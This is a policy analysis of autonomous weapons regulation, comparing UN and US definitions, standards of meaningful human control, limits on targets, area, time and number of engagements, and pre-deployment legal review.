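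The Pentagon's effort to put AI into more weapons has revived a dispute about these definitions. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for an update and considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. An update looks like the better course. The distinction between targets chosen by a person and targets chosen by a machine is still useful, but "specific target groups" could mean the ships of one convoy or every ship of one type. The directive could borrow the chair's explanation. It could also replace "intended to" with a requirement that tests show what the weapon does.

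The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers would then have less to gain from arguing that their products are only semi-autonomous.

For now, states can keep using their own terms. In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina adopt the UN wording of December 2025 for their test cases but expect the cases to work with national definitions too. That is convenient for an exercise, but in a real inspection two governments could classify the same drone differently while each followed its own rules.

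### Five systems under both definitions

The table applies the two definitions to five common kinds of system. These are readings of the texts and not official rulings.

| System | UN elements, paragraph 25 | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode | Inside | Autonomous |
| Homing missile aimed at one ship | Outside | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering munition searching for radars | Inside | Autonomous |
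| Drone that locks on in its last kilometre | Outside | Semi-autonomous |
| Software that lists targets for approval | Outside | Neither |

A close-in gun such as the Phalanx detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at a threat with no input from the crew. People set its criteria beforehand, but setting general criteria does not exclude a system from the definition. The gun mostly shoots at missiles, but it could kill the crew of an aircraft, so it meets the condition about loss of life. Czechia had asked the group not to include missile defences automatically, but a test based on capability does include them. Inclusion has limited consequences because it means only that the measures for control apply, and those are meant to depend on context.

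The rules do not cover the homing missile because its crew chose the ship and the seeker only steers towards it. Firing at a group is harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes an air-to-air missile that picks one aircraft from a hostile group while its software screens out nearby airliners. It then asks how this differs from sending a robot soldier into a village to kill enemy soldiers and spare civilians. On the chair's reading, the rules do not cover the missile if its crew identified that particular formation, but they do cover the robot because it is given only a category of target. This distinction is workable, but a missile outside the rules could still endanger the airliners.

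Radar-hunting munitions such as Israel's Harpy are the clearest case. The operators choose a kind of target and an area, and the weapon finds the radar. If they instead send it against only one radar they have already located, it falls outside the definition for that attack. The 2016 report had warned lawmakers that a weapon has a definite degree of autonomy only once someone has set it in motion with particular instructions. A ministry reviewing the Harpy before buying it cannot know what instructions every crew will give, so it should treat the weapon as autonomous.

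A pilot using a lock-on drone marks a vehicle on the screen, and software flies the last stretch. Ukrainian units use this method against jamming. The rules don't cover the drone because the pilot selected the target. The November 2024 draft might have covered it, because that draft included systems able to "identify and/or select" targets, and the software has to keep recognising the marked vehicle.

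Suppose, though, that smoke hides the vehicle and the software locks on to a similar one beside it, so the drone attacks something nobody chose. Under the UN text, this capability is a good reason to include the drone in the definition. Under the American text, the drone stays semi-autonomous if its makers intended it to hit only marked targets. Testers should therefore check what such software does after it loses its target.

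The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia resembles this kind because its operators sent it to a particular gas station, but both definitions cover it because they left the software to choose which object to hit there. Russia could reply that the station itself was the specific target, but the list of object types in the drone's code would be evidence against that.

### Software that proposes targets

The software in the last row is outside both definitions because it does not engage anything. This is the largest gap in the rules. For example, a program might search drone video and phone records and propose a hundred buildings a day, of which an officer approves eighty for aircraft to bomb. If the officer and the pilots choose every strike from the list, no autonomous weapon has taken part. If the army instead removes the officer and sends the program's output straight to armed drones, the program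 and the drones are operating together, and paragraph 25 applies to the whole arrangement. The program makes the same mistakes in both cases, and the only difference is an approval that could take an hour or a few seconds.

One argument for widening the scope is that rules about weapons may miss many of the choices that decide who is attacked. Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will perform only tasks near the end of the targeting process, such as matching an object to a profile, after people and other systems have done most of the work of narrowing down targets. Decision-support systems are used to make those earlier choices. Their errors can also spread further, because a bad target list can mislead every unit that receives it, while a bad target profile affects the weapons that carry it. An army could also avoid rules limited to autonomous weapons by adding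 a button for human approval.

There are serious arguments against extending the rules to decision-support software. Sari himself separates the two kinds of system, because an autonomous weapon applies force, while decision-support software only informs a person who may do so. That person remains bound by the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Australia told the group that it did not understand the text as aiming to cover software that merely supplies information to an autonomous weapon. A wider definition would also be hard to limit, since maps, weather forecasts and translation tools all influence attacks. India was already worried that the reference to technological components could hamper civilian research, because most such components have peaceful uses. Several of the measures would also make no sense for a program that produces lists, because it has no flight to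 cut short and does not patrol an area.

These are good reasons not to stretch paragraph 25, but they do not justify leaving the software without rules of its own. A roadmap could cover only programs that propose a particular person or object for attack, which would leave out maps and forecasts. It could require tests of how often the proposals are wrong, a display of the evidence behind each one, and a record of who approved it and how long that took. It could also treat the software as part of a weapon once its proposals go to that weapon without a human decision in between.

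Such rules would fit naturally in the broader pledges on military AI. Adding them to the UN elements would be harder, because China and Russia spent the last week trying to narrow the definition and any one state can block consensus. A defence ministry can write the same requirements into its own targeting orders and software contracts without waiting for consensus.

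## How much human control is enough

A person has some control over every autonomous weapon, if only because someone has to switch it on. Almost everyone in the debate thinks that is too little control, but few people want an operator to approve every shot that a ship's gun fires at a missile. A standard of control has to fall somewhere in between, and the best-known proposal is "meaningful human control".

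### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and has pressed for it since 2013. In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), its managing partner, Richard Moyes, starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who simply presses "fire" when a computer indicates a target, without being aware of what is happening, does not really control the attack. He concludes that human control must be substantial. Moyes accepts that "meaningful" does not specify how substantial, but he argues that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be no more specific, and that states should work out what control consists of rather than worry about the adjective.

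The words "individual attacks" matter more. IHL requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to judge whether that attack is lawful. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some boundary in space and time. Otherwise an army could treat a month-long offensive as one attack, have a general approve it once, and call it lawful on balance even if many of the strikes were not. Moyes fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the idea of an attack in this way. National weapons reviews would do little to prevent this, because the reviewers would be applying the same broadened idea. He concludes that a machine must not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

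Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, divided control into four elements, which Moyes's paper explains in more detail:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon responds in expected ways, seldom fails, does no unwanted damage when it does fail, and works in a way its users can understand.
- Accurate information. Users know what result they want, which objects the weapon will treat as targets, what its warhead does, and what the surroundings are like, including where civilians are.
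- Timely judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention. A person activates the weapon on the basis of fresh information. If it runs for a long time, someone may also need to be able to stop it.
- Accountability. This covers the commander, but also the people who build and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

The four elements add up, so a weakness in one reduces control overall. As a rule of thumb, Moyes says that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer running time means less control, because people and vehicles move and the commander's aims may change. A large stretch of open sea can still be easier to predict than a few streets. Moyes says that each element needs a test of sufficiency but sets no thresholds and leaves the tests to states, so an army can go through the whole list using its own standards.

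### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to explain what makes control meaningful. They adapt an account of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and are truly their own. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control of a system made up of machines and people.

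Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. If the facts change so that an attack would be wrong, the system's behaviour has to change too. Tracing means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly blame them for the results.

Suppose a lieutenant in a bunker sees a red box labeled "hostile vehicle" appear on her screen. She has no picture of the vehicle and no map, and her orders allow her ten seconds to decide whether to fire. She presses the button, and the missile destroys an ambulance.

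A human was in the loop, but the system fails on tracking because it did not respond to a decisive reason not to fire, the wounded people inside the ambulance. The software could not tell an ambulance from an army truck, and the lieutenant could not see the vehicle, so the system behaved exactly as it would have if the target had been a truck.

It also fails on tracing, because no one person understood what the system would do, although the people involved had most of the necessary knowledge between them. The lieutenant did not know what kinds of mistake the software makes. Its engineers did, but they did not know that anyone would fire on its output within ten seconds. The colonel who wrote the ten-second order had never seen the test results.

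Either condition can be met without the other. Suppose the colonel had read the test results, knew that the software often confused ambulances with trucks, and gave the order anyway. Tracing would succeed, since a prosecutor would know whom to charge, but the missile would still hit the ambulance, so tracking would fail. Now suppose the software was very good at recognising ambulances but nobody using it knew when it would stop working. Tracking would hold for a while without tracing. A control roadmap needs both, because tracking protects the people the weapon might hit and tracing ensures that someone is responsible for what happens to them.

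The theory also explains how people can control a weapon without firing it themselves. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode may pass both tests if its crew understands it well and switches it on only when nothing but missiles is likely to come near.

The theory is harder to apply in an inspection. A commander's reasons to win can conflict with a civilian's reasons to stay alive, so the theory needs an outside standard, such as international humanitarian law, to determine which reasons count. Testers can partly check tracking by putting an ambulance in front of the sensors and seeing whether the system holds fire. To check tracing, they would have to question people about what they understood, which takes more work, and the answers are easier to fake.

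### Different levels for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single formula for all weapons and start from three roles that people must keep. First, a person must be a fail-safe who catches the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into labelling a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. Newer software is much better, but it can still go wrong in ways that a person would notice at a glance. Second, a person must be an "accountability attractor", who knows and decides enough to be held criminally responsible if the attack is a war crime. Third, a person must be a moral agent, because a decision to kill someone or destroy their property must come from a being capable of moral choice.

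The amount of control these roles require depends on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Amoroso and Tamburrini use five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
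| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, such as targets already chosen in planning, or places without civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person can stop it | By agreed exception, for defences that fire only at objects |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | Nowhere, unless very tight limits on area and time make the choice of target effectively human |

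Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on each exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini count a salvo of missiles fired at one specific line of tanks as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because people chose the tanks. They are warier of Britain's Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches for vehicles inside a box the operator has drawn on the map. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that lets a person pick the target with a laser.

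It makes sense to vary the level of human control by weapon and place. A strict default with exceptions would be much harder to get states to adopt. If states decided on exceptions by consensus, as they do in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), one government could block every exception, and countries whose armed forces rely on radar-hunting drones would probably not join. A defence ministry could still use the strict default internally and require its officers to justify each departure from it.

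Boulanin and colleagues, writing for SIPRI and the ICRC, start from their three kinds of measures (limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings and human supervision) rather than levels of control. More of one can make up for less of another. For example, a torpedo with no communication link may be acceptable in a closed area of sea, while a drone over a town may need a live video link and a very short flight.

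They also set a legal threshold, under which the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them as the law requires. Ethics may require more, especially if the weapon targets people. The ICRC took a similar position in the last week of the UN talks. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This seems the most workable of the standards so far, because investigators can compare the effects a commander expected with what happened. It does not define "reasonable" certainty, which will depend on limits set for each mission.

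### The dispute over wording

The American standard, set out in Directive 3000.09, refers to judgment rather than control. It calls for weapons designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service has explained that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. An officer can exercise judgement in a planning room hours before an attack, whereas "control" suggests that someone is still operating the weapon.

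The CCW's expert group tried to reach a compromise with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement" and "control" with a version of the American "appropriate". Varella reports that delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025. By the March 2026 session, several states wanted binding language that would require such judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Campaigners had noticed that the phrase omits "meaningful", and UNODA lists a side event at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

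The chair's draft report of July 2026 referred to "human judgement and control". During the final week he proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel said the original order could suggest continuous human control while the weapon is operating. Pakistan replied that if "human" applied only to judgement, someone could read the text as letting a machine control itself. Norway said the original phrase was already a major concession, but it was willing to consider the new order if the rest of the package kept the substance.

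In the next sentence, which was probably more important, the chair proposed that people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that using the weapon will comply with IHL. Norway objected that this could make a judgement before activation sufficient in every case, although the law requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change. It wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the system operates. Singapore thought that a similar Irish proposal implied constant control, which is impossible when air defences have seconds to react. Norway answered that people need this ability only at the moments when the law requires a judgement. Israel had the opposite objection to the chair's sentence, that it might require a human determination for each use.

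Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander can be fully diligent before launch and still have no way to influence what the weapon does next.

Paragraph 36 of the adopted report uses the reversed phrase, "control and human judgment". Türkiye took the elements to create no new obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, it also stated that subparagraph (d), on systems that change their own missions, allows them to perform autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) presents the adopted text as affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The text allows both readings, which is presumably why the report could pass by consensus.

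### One mission under four wordings

Suppose an officer sends six loitering munitions to search 15 kilometres of road for two hours and attack any rocket launchers they find. The officer has approved the road, the time and the target profile, but nobody will approve the individual strikes, and jamming will probably cut the radio link soon after launch.

Under Article 36's account of "meaningful human control", whether the mission has enough human control depends on whether its six strikes count as one attack. If scouts have just seen a single battery of launchers on the road and the munitions will arrive within minutes, one judgement can cover all six strikes. After an hour and a half, the battery may have left and a crane truck may be repairing power lines in the same place. A strike then would need a new judgement, which nobody could pass on to the munitions. The two-hour mission therefore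 probably fails the test, although a ten-minute version might pass.

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows the mission as planned, provided the officer understands the weapon and has good grounds to expect lawful strikes. It does not require a person to approve each engagement, but it could still rule out the mission if the munitions were so unreliable that the officer had no basis for a judgment.

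A standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" would probably allow the mission on a desert road, but on a road through villages it is a reason to shorten the search or require a working link. However, the same state that launches the munitions assesses the context. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 was also provisional and left open the nature of any future instrument.

Türkiye and Norway accepted the same report, but whether the mission satisfies "control and human judgment" depends on whose interpretation prevails. On Türkiye's reading, the officer has exercised control by setting the mission's parameters, so the munitions may proceed. On the reading Norway wanted, someone must be able to act when families start fleeing along the road, so the mission doesn't meet the requirement once the link is lost.

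In all four cases, IHL would still forbid the attack if the officer could not anticipate and limit its effects. If Sari is right that verification cannot be completed at activation, an officer who gives approval leaves part of the verification to the munitions' software, however well the officer planned the mission.

A roadmap could avoid much of the dispute by specifying when a mission has gone on too long or spread too widely to count as one attack, and when someone must be able to act on new information after launch. The choice between "meaningful" and "appropriate" would then make little practical difference.

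### Whether machines might obey the law better

All these standards are based on the assumption that human control protects civilians. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who helped write the 2019 experts' roadmap, has long questioned that assumption. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully because they are frightened, angry or frustrated. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, which Arkin has cited, about one in ten soldiers and marines reported hitting a civilian or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so engineers could program it to hold fire until it has much better evidence than a frightened soldier would wait for. It might also aim more precisely. Arkin does not claim that machines can already do this or take for granted that they will. He has written of "daunting problems", including how to build software that distinguishes targets well enough.

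Arkin's argument is serious, but it only compares a machine acting alone with a soldier acting alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that machines and people make different mistakes, so a weapon with a better average record could still hit a school bus that any soldier would have recognised. A person and a machine checking each other might do better than either alone, at least when there is time. Arkin's idea of a software "governor" that blocks unlawful attacks would also work on a weapon whose targets a soldier chooses, so armies could get some of the restraint he wants while soldiers still decide whether to attack.

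A second reply concerns responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If an autonomous weapon destroys a clinic, the commander, the programmers and the lawyers who reviewed it may all truthfully say that they did not foresee it. A state could agree to pay for all such damage regardless of fault, but compensation does not condemn anyone for a crime. The philosopher Susanne Burri answers that a conscientious commander uses the weapon only where there is good reason to expect it to behave acceptably, and that a commander who uses it anywhere else is to blame. This works well for a short mission in familiar surroundings but less well in a crowded city, where the commander may be unable to tell whether conditions still resemble those in which the weapon performed well.

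Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, bases the objection from dignity on the claim that killers must acknowledge their victims as persons, even in war. When a weapon selects its own target, he argues, nobody has decided that this particular person should die. Burri replies that a machine running its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. The comparison is weak because people build the machine and send it out to kill, which they don't do with lions.

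To make their case, supporters of autonomy would need evidence from realistic trials in which weapons and trained soldiers face the same situations with the same information. The trials should count unlawful attacks by both and include an enemy who tries to fool the sensors. They would also have to test soldiers assisted by software, since that is the real alternative in many missions. The trials would be hardest for weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put wounded or surrendering fighters at serious risk. Even good results with carefully programmed weapons would not prove that armies will program theirs carefully; the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, for example, went to a gas station in a city.

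Critics who argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap have to show that the gap would remain even if the law made commanders answer for launching a weapon they did not understand. They also have to explain how the result differs from an ordinary accident, such as a shell misfiring because of a faulty fuse, for which nobody may be criminally liable either. The difference is probably one of degree. A shell with a faulty fuse has malfunctioned, while an autonomous weapon can select a target nobody foresaw even when all its parts are working as designed.

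No trial could prove an appeal to dignity right or wrong, so those who make one have a different burden. They would have to explain why it wrongs a soldier more to be selected by a machine than to be hit by an artillery shell fired at a map square, which also kills people nobody individually chose. They should also say whether they would keep the rule if it led to more civilian deaths. Sparrow's argument gives them some reason to keep it for weapons that hunt people.

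## Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

When jamming cuts the link to a weapon, the only controls left are the limits its crew set before launch. A crew can limit what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may search, and how many attacks it may make. In the earlier example, an officer sends six loitering munitions along 15 kilometres of road for two hours to find rocket launchers. The officer could load a target profile that matches one model of launcher. A geofence could keep the munitions over one stretch of road, and a timer could make them disarm and crash in a field when the search ends. Each munition can strike only once, so launching six limits the attacks to six. A drone that carries several bombs, or a launcher that can be reloaded, needs a limit in its software or its orders.

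These limits matter because people decide to attack some time before the weapon strikes. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out that this decision rests on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike. People have to assume less when the weapon searches a smaller area for a shorter time.

### The limits in the UN text

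The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS said that the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting "the scale of the operation". The restrictions it listed cover types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself.

On 1 September 2026, three days before the group adopted its report, the chair proposed deleting the text's reference to the number of engagements. According to a United Nations transcript, he said there was no consensus that this reference was needed when the text already limited the scale of the operation. Germany and South Korea agreed that "scale" covered it. Czechia argued that a system facing many incoming threats may have to fire many times in a very short time. Türkiye said that nobody can sensibly fix the number in advance when several platforms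 work together. Italy feared that a cap would lead to more weapons, presumably because an army could get around a limit on each weapon by buying more.

Egypt replied that the cap was one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify. Ireland was concerned that the longer a weapon operates, the further the use of force moves from the human judgement behind it, and saw a cap as one of the few concrete checks on that. Portugal thought the number was relevant to how grave a violation is.

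Czechia is right about missile defence, but its example supports setting a high cap for missile defences, not omitting caps in general. "Scale" can include the number of attacks, but two governments can disagree about scale indefinitely, while an inspector can count attacks.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the limits were obligatory. Ireland wanted the whole list to be mandatory, while Czechia, Spain and South Korea saw it as a set of examples. India asked to replace "restricting" with the more neutral "adjusting", which could also cover loosening the limits.

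These limits are of little use if the weapon can change them, so the draft required a person to carry out or authorise any substantial change to the target or mission parameters. Türkiye wanted this requirement to apply only while the weapon was active in an operation, and suggested that a person might instead authorise the later use of a system that had already modified itself. It argued that weapons under jamming or cyberattack need some freedom to defend themselves and finish the mission. India asked what counts as a substantial change. New Zealand proposed replacing "substantially" with "materially", to cover small changes with large effects. "Materially" seems the better word, because even a small change, such as ten extra minutes of searching, could bring the munitions over the road just as school ends.

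### How limits change the expected number of mistakes

A simple calculation shows how much area and time matter. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

Expected misidentifications = civilian vehicles in the area × looks per vehicle × errors per look

Each time the software checks whether a vehicle matches the profile counts as one "look". An error means that the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a rocket launcher.

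Suppose 100 civilian vehicles use the 15 kilometres of road during the two hours, and the software classifies each one twice, with a 0.5% chance of error each time. The officer should then expect, on average, one misidentification of a civilian vehicle per mission (100 × 2 × 0.005 = 1).

The officer could instead cut the search to 3 kilometres and 30 minutes, a fifth of the area and a quarter of the time. If traffic is spread evenly, the area contains 20 vehicles, and the software has time to look at each one an average of 0.5 times. With the software's accuracy unchanged, the expected number of errors is 20 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.05, or one in every 20 missions.

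Real traffic isn't spread evenly, and the 3 kilometres might include a village market. The shorter search also finds fewer launchers unless the officer knows roughly where they are. Tight limits therefore hinder an army that uses autonomous weapons to do its scouting much more than one that has fresh reports from scouts.

A mission with a low error rate may still be unlawful. Boulanin and colleagues describe a dispute over whether IHL regulates only the effects of attacks or also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. On the first view, an officer with good evidence for the figure of 0.05 has most of what is needed to justify the mission. On the second, the officer must also have judged what the munitions are likely to meet on that road, however low the error rate is.

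### What a cap adds

The calculation depends on testers' estimate of the error rate, and conditions at the front may differ from those on the test range. Suppose mud and camouflage netting push the true rate to 5%, ten times what the officer was told.

| Mission | Expected errors at 0.5% | Expected errors at 5% | Most wrongful strikes with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km for two hours | 1 | 10 | 2 |
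| 3 km for 30 minutes | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |

Limits on area and time reduce the expected number of errors in proportion, so if the estimated error rate is ten times too low, the forecast is too. A cap on the number of attacks holds whatever the error rate is. An officer who launches two munitions can hit at most two wrong vehicles, even if the software misidentifies ten. But the cap does not limit how many people each strike kills, and one strike on a full bus can kill dozens.

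Caps matter more because weapons share software. If a crane truck looks like a rocket launcher to one munition, it probably looks like one to all six. Suppose the officer requires two munitions to agree before either attacks. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same truck in 0.5% of 0.5% of cases, or one in 40,000. If their errors are identical, the rate stays at one in 200. A second check helps more if it uses a different kind of sensor and software trained on different data.

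Shared errors also come in clusters. In an extreme case, the software might make no mistakes on 199 missions and then, in fog, misread every vehicle at every look on the 200th. With 100 vehicles and two looks at each, that is 200 errors in 200 missions, still an average of one per mission. The officer's forecast would not change, but on the foggy day every civilian on the road would be in danger, and only the cap would limit how many vehicles the munitions hit.

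A cap on the number of attacks per mission isn't enough when a condition such as fog could make many munitions misidentify their targets. If 50 units launch six munitions each in the same fog, they could hit 300 wrong vehicles before anyone notices a pattern. An army would also need to cap the total across all units, at least until staff have checked the first strikes.

### The ICRC's two proposed rules

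The calculation covers vehicles that the software misidentifies, but a weapon can also identify its target correctly and still hit civilians. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to exclusively civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries the soldiers. Better image recognition wouldn't help, because the bus looks the same throughout.

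The ICRC would address this by restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. IHL also lets armies attack objects that have become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, such as a bridge on a supply route or a hotel that serves as a headquarters. These objects can regain their protection between launch and impact, which is much less likely for a tank. The rule would have forbidden the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia whether or not the gas station was supplying the Russian army's opponents.

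The rule would stop an army from sending a munition to attack any bus on a supply route, but not from sending it after one particular bus, because the munition would then fall outside the UN definition. Brazil's concern about munitions that hunt a chosen target for hours therefore also applies to the ICRC's example.

Armies have mostly followed a similar restriction, although the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a recent trend towards loosening it. The ICRC also wants states to use such weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, a stricter condition that would rule out most roads.

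According to the ICRC, earlier versions of the chair's text, including those of May and December 2025, restricted targets to military ones. The December version used the term "military objects", which is vaguer than the ICRC's phrase and could perhaps cover things an army has only borrowed, such as trucks. The same paragraph confined the weapon to a defined perimeter. During a week in March 2026, the group worked through the whole text, and the chair circulated new wording for the part containing the target restriction. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that Belgium warned delegates that week against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". The draft report of July 2026 omitted the restriction. In August the ICRC asked states to restore it, and on 1 September the campaign group Stop Killer Robots expressed regret that both the restriction and the perimeter had been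 removed.

The restriction was most likely cut because it goes beyond existing law, which allows attacks on objects that are military targets only because of how they are used. Several governments opposed anything that looked like a new legal standard. Czechia, for example, said that control and judgement should not create a standard that went beyond international humanitarian law.

The ICRC's other rule would prohibit any autonomous weapon designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The rule would still allow a weapon that recognises tanks, even though it kills the crew. Together, the two rules would have prohibited the Zaporizhzhia drone and the quadcopters near Bakhmut that attacked everything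 they encountered.

Besides the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering fighters, the ICRC raises two concerns that have little to do with battlefields. Police and other security forces may use such weapons once they exist, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals may also acquire or modify them. These concerns are reasons to stop states from developing the weapons at all, because limits on area and time work only if users choose to follow them.

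Human Rights Watch supports a prohibition on targeting people but told the UN group that the prohibition could wait for negotiations. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 3 December 2026) calls for states to return to the prohibition urgently.

### Military objections

Commanders can object that limits designed for attacks on ships and radars don't work in cities. At sea, an officer can set a large area of operation that contains only warships. In a city, the enemy drives ordinary vans and works from apartment blocks, so few targets are military by nature, and even a small area contains thousands of civilians. Limits strict enough to protect them would rule out almost every attack the weapon could make.

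The limits are partly meant to do this, since the calculation gives its worst results in those places. The restriction also hinders an army less than it seems to. The rules do not cover lock-on drones, so a pilot can still choose a van or a building and let software fly the last stretch, as the Ukrainian crew did at Borysivka. The restriction affects only attacks where the crew cannot see the target for long enough to choose it. Heavy jamming may make this common, and the army then loses attacks that the law would otherwise allow.

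An enemy may also learn the limits and exploit them. If autonomous weapons may attack only military vehicles, the enemy can move its rockets in delivery trucks. If the weapons search for only 30 minutes, it can hide in a garage until they stop. States could reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of limit they use and keeping the values for each mission secret until an investigator needs them. The use of delivery trucks is harder to counter. Armies already face the same problem when an enemy hides in a hospital or among refugees. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but it still requires the attacker to take care and doesn't allow attacks on all hospitals because an enemy has hidden in one.

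The objection to the ban on targeting people is the hardest to answer. Soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight, and an army may shell a trench without identifying anyone in it. It seems odd to forbid a drone that would attack only the soldiers in that trench, especially if it would spare a medic whom a shell would kill.

One reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people is that a soldier's status can change in a second. IHL forbids "no quarter", the refusal to take prisoners, and a weapon that searches for human shapes may arrive long after its target has dropped his rifle. An artillery gunner can't see him either, but the shell lands within a minute or so of the decision to fire. This reason is much weaker for a weapon that flies over a trench for 60 seconds with no civilians nearby than for one that searches for an hour. For the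 shorter flight, the case for a ban depends mainly on the ICRC's worries about policing and proliferation, or on the appeal to dignity. Proliferation seems a sufficient reason for a ban, because a weapon that recognises people is small, cheap to copy and just as useful to a murderer. But that is a judgement about the world after the war, and a commander who is short of soldiers may weigh it differently.

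### Applying the limits to a case

In 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a collection of test cases for arguments of this kind. An earlier UNIDIR study had found that states disagree about how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons but are strongly interested in practical measures for complying with it. The collection, by Persi Paoli and colleagues, covers land, sea and air, in wars between states and in wars involving armed groups. Governments can use it to test their rules of engagement or train legal advisers. It deliberately gives no legal conclusions, and its user guide explains how to apply national doctrine to the cases and vary the operational details.

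To apply the same method to an invented case, suppose a government is fighting an armed group that carries mortars in ordinary pickup trucks around a market town. Hills block the radio link. The army plans to send a drone with four bombs to search the town and the surrounding valleys for six hours and attack any pickup with a tube in the back. If 200 civilian pickups use the area, and the software classifies each one six times with an error rate of 0.5%, the army should expect six misidentifications. The drone could easily use all four bombs on farmers carrying irrigation pipes.

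A pickup is not military by nature, so the ICRC's restriction would rule out this target profile. The army could instead write a profile for mortars, which are military by nature, and limit it to a mortar that has just fired, which the drone locates by the flash. The mortar's crew would be standing beside it, but their presence would not trigger the weapon.

The army could then exclude the town and limit the search to one valley where scouts have seen the mortars, for 20 minutes before dawn. It could allow the drone to drop one bomb, after which the drone returns and staff examine its pictures. If five civilian pickups pass and the software checks each once, the expected number of errors falls to 0.025 per mission, or an average of one every 40 missions, even if the new profile is no more accurate than the old one.

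When the harvest begins, 50 pickups drive through the valley before dawn to avoid the heat. With the same settings, the expected number of errors rises to 0.25 per mission, or an average of one error every four missions. Staff would have to count the traffic again before each launch because they could not rely on the previous day's approval.

If the group then moves its mortars into a courtyard in the town, no combination of limits allows a usable mission. The army must either give someone a live view of the courtyard or hold its fire while the mortars keep shelling its soldiers.

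## Legal review, testing and approval before use

The officer who sends six loitering munitions along a road relies on an error rate of 0.5% and can't check that figure at the front, so engineers have to measure it before the weapon arrives. Lawyers also have to decide beforehand whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, and someone senior has to accept the remaining risk. The United States has published one of the most detailed procedures for this, Directive 3000.09, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it.

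### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only about 20 are publicly known to have a regular review procedure. A country that imports drones has the same duty as the country that makes them, though it may never see the test data. The United States has not joined the protocol and reviews weapons under its own regulations.

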